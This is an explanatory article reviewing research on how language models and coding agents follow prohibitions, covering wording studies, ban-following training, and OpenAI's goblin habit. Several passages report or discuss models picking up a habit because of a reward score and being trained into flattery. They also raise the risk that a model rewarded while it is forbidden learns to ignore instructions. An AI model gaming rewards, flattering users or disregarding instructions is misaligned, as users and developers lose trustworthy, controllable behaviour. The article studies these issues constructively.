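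A follow-up tested Claude Opus on eight new constraints, nearly all plain bans on common programming tools. The model broke only one, a ban on a Python toolkit called urllib, but broke it in all nine runs. It avoided urllib when connecting to a website but used part of it to read the web address, so it may have misunderstood how much the ban covered. These results are evidence against the idea that "do not use Y" is difficult to follow in general.

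The two studies are compatible because an agent can obey a rule and still fail at its task. It might follow "handle edge cases" so thoroughly that it never fixes the bug, or ignore "do not refactor unrelated code" and fix the bug anyway. Neither study can show the effect of wording, because those two rules require different behaviour. To test wording, researchers have to keep the request the same and change only the phrasing.

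### The same rule in different words

Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, did this with a single rule. They added it to the rules files of 86 coding tasks, and it required a short comment, "# @tracked", in every Python function that the agent added or changed. They ran each task three times with each wording. The table shows how often every function had the comment:

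| Wording | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: "Add the comment…" | 78.0% | 71.6% | 6.7% |
| Direct, with a reason | 77.2% | 49.4% | 20.4% |
| Conditional: "If you add or modify a Python function…" | 64.2% | 35.6% | 0.8% |
| Prohibition: "Never add or modify a Python function without…" | 70.7% | 17.3% | 0.4% |

The difference between the direct wording and the prohibition was not significant for Opus 5 but was very large for Sonnet 5. A fourth model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, almost never added the comment, whatever the wording.

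This is good evidence that a developer shouldn't phrase a request to do something as a ban. It is weaker evidence about instructions that only forbid something, because an agent can obey "never delete files" by leaving the files alone, while "never modify a function without the comment" still requires it to write the comment. Tsuchida and colleagues also tested only one sentence of each kind, so another prohibition might have worked better.

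Adding a reason for the rule, as Anthropic recommends, had no consistent benefit. The reason given was that the company's auditing system used the comment to find functions an agent had touched. With it, gpt-oss-120b obeyed the rule more often, Sonnet 5 obeyed it less often, and Opus 5 did not change. Anthropic argues that Claude can generalise from an explanation, which should help most when a rule doesn't cover every case. This rule was already exact, so there was little for a model to infer from the explanation.

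Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, tested more phrasings on more models. They asked for answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, and a program counted the words. These are averages for 11 models:

| Instruction | Answers with the right number of words |
|---|---|
| "Answer using exactly N words" | 49.5% |
| "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" | 50.1% |
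| "Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words" | 46.9% |
| "Do not use more or fewer than N words" | 39.0% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N" | 28.9% |

Unclear meaning can't be the whole explanation. Five human readers judged the first and last instructions in the table, along with four other wordings. They took the last instruction to mean exactly N words in 90% of their judgments, and they all agreed that both the plain request and "Your answer should have no length other than N words" required exactly N words. Yet in a separate run, the models followed the "no length other than" wording only 36.9% of the time, compared with 49.2% for the plain request.

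Negative wording alone doesn't explain the pattern either. The second and third instructions each contain two negatives, yet the models followed them about as often as the plain request. In a further test, nine models given the positive wording "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N" produced the right length only 36.7% of the time, compared with 54.9% for the original request and 33.8% for the worst instruction in the table. The wordings that did well all contain the phrase "exactly N words", so the models may depend more on a familiar phrase than on whether the instruction is negative.

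Some newer models handled a simple "do not" well. Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 averaged about 68% with both the plain request and "Do not use more or fewer than N words". The clumsier "Avoid using any number of words other than N" still lowered the scores of Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 by 16 to 20 percentage points each.

Zhan and colleagues also tested requests for replies in JSON, a strict data format. The "avoid" wording did best, with 20.6% compliance against 13.1% for the positive wording. But GPT-4o mini accounts for that entire increase, and four of the six models almost never complied with any wording, so the result is weak evidence that prohibitions suit formatting rules.

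#### Offering an alternative, or not naming the thing

Telling a model what to do instead may help more than removing the word "not". *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) examined models that play a particular kind of person, whose traits can spill over into answers where they don't belong. An instruction that said where a trait applied, and how to answer everywhere else, contained the spillover in more of the 31 test cases than a prohibition alone. But in one task that forced the model to choose between two options, it succeeded in only three of five cases.

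It is also unclear whether developers should avoid naming the forbidden thing. *Semantic Gravity Wells* also suggests, without testing it, replacing "Paris" with a description such as "the word that rhymes with 'ferris'", but the model would have to work out the word to avoid it. In Freeburg's experiment with em dashes, naming the dash worked much better than asking for flowing prose, a request close to Anthropic's recommended wording. Alternatives may still be worth trying, because phrasing can affect how active a concept is inside a model, and people do better with plans that replace a habit than with plans that only forbid it.

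### Training a model to follow a ban

In the pink elephant experiment, Castricato and colleagues used a system prompt that forbade one topic and told the model to discuss another instead, such as British universities rather than American ones. The two OpenHermes models still did no better with the ban than without it, so the researchers tried to train them to follow such instructions, using a method they call Direct Principle Feedback.

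They made the training examples with other AI models:

1. GPT-4 listed about 2,500 pairs of similar things, such as Nike and Adidas.
2. A second model wrote conversations in which a chatbot ended up mentioning the forbidden member of a pair.
3. The same model criticised the chatbot's last reply and rewrote it without the forbidden topic.
4. Training made the OpenHermes models more likely to produce the rewritten reply and less likely to produce the original.

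The usual approach at the time was to have a person or an AI model rank several replies. Here the rewriting automatically produced a better and a worse reply that differed mainly in the behaviour the researchers wanted to change. The full set contained about 162,000 conversations.

| Model | Mentions without the ban | Mentions with the ban | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes-7B, before training | 33% | 36% | −0.09 |
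| OpenHermes-7B, after training | 34% | 17% | 0.50 |
| OpenHermes-13B, before training | 34% | 34% | 0 |
| OpenHermes-13B, after training | 34% | 15% | 0.56 |

The models seem to have learned to obey a ban on whatever the prompt named, not just to avoid certain topics. The middle columns show that without the ban, they mentioned the topics as often as before. The pairs in the test also had not appeared in the training examples. The models' scores on general tests changed little.

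Training brought these small models close to GPT-4's 13%, but not to full compliance. Some of the test conversations were difficult because the user asked directly about the forbidden topic, but a company that must never mention a competitor could hardly accept a 15% failure rate. Castricato and colleagues left tests of bans on two things at once, or on a whole category, to later work.

The failure rates are weak evidence about current models, but the experiment is still useful because it compares the same model before and after training, with an identically worded ban. The share removed rose from roughly zero to about half.

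### OpenAI's goblins

Training can also cause the behaviour that a developer later has to prohibit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company's models started putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%.

OpenAI traced the habit to "Nerdy", one of several personalities that ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so Nerdy replies mentioned them nearly 80 times as often as other replies did. The call for "playful use of language" in Nerdy's system prompt was only part of the cause. During training, OpenAI had used an automatic score to reward replies that suited the personality. In 76% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the score tended to be higher for answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin"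 than for other answers to the same problem.

The company gave that reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. OpenAI thinks that as the model wrote more replies mentioning goblins, some of those replies became examples for later training, which made the model even more likely to mention goblins.

OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. It had begun training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, so that model had the habit too. When employees noticed this in Codex, the company's coding agent, OpenAI added an instruction to the agent's prompt not to talk about goblins.

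This is a natural test of whether a prohibition can suppress a habit that training has strengthened, but OpenAI's post doesn't report how often GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins with and without the instruction. Somebody could measure this fairly easily, because the post includes a command, meant for users who want the goblin mentions back, that deletes every line containing "goblins" from Codex's instructions. Running the same tasks with and without those lines would show what share of the mentions the instruction removes.

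The post also gives no figures for a model trained entirely without the reward, so it doesn't show how well the permanent fix worked. Removing the cause still has clear advantages, because a model that never acquired the habit doesn't need an instruction against it. An instruction has to be in the prompt every time, and it can get lost or conflict with something else, as happens with the rules that developers write for agents.

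#### Forbidding a behaviour while rewarding it

Adding the ban during training while leaving the reward in place might not have solved OpenAI's problem. A model that scores higher for mentioning goblins when its prompt forbids them is being rewarded for disobedience, and it could learn to ignore that instruction and perhaps others.

Inoculation prompting, which AI researchers described in late 2025, takes the opposite approach. They ask for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompt, hoping the model will learn to do it only on request. The goblin habit is a reason for some caution about relying on this, since OpenAI rewarded it under the Nerdy prompt and it also appeared without that prompt. The habit isn't a fair test of the technique, because OpenAI asked for playfulness in the prompt and never mentioned goblins.

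#### Can training consist mainly of prohibitions?

In *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, Cheng (2026) argues that developers should train models mainly on what people reject. People's preferences between two good answers depend on the situation and are impossible to write down in full. People also tend to favour answers that agree with them, so training on their preferences teaches models to flatter. Errors such as a false statement or an invented citation are easier to identify one by one, and Cheng thinks ruling out enough of them would leave mostly acceptable answers. He cites research in which models trained only with penalties for wrong answers did as well on mathematics as models trained by standard methods.

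The argument is most convincing for mathematics, where a program can check whether an answer is wrong. Cheng accepts that the approach may not suit tone and creativity, and the goblins show why. OpenAI could penalise the word "goblin" only after somebody had noticed it. When it looked further, it found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics. It also found many uses of "frog", but most were legitimate.
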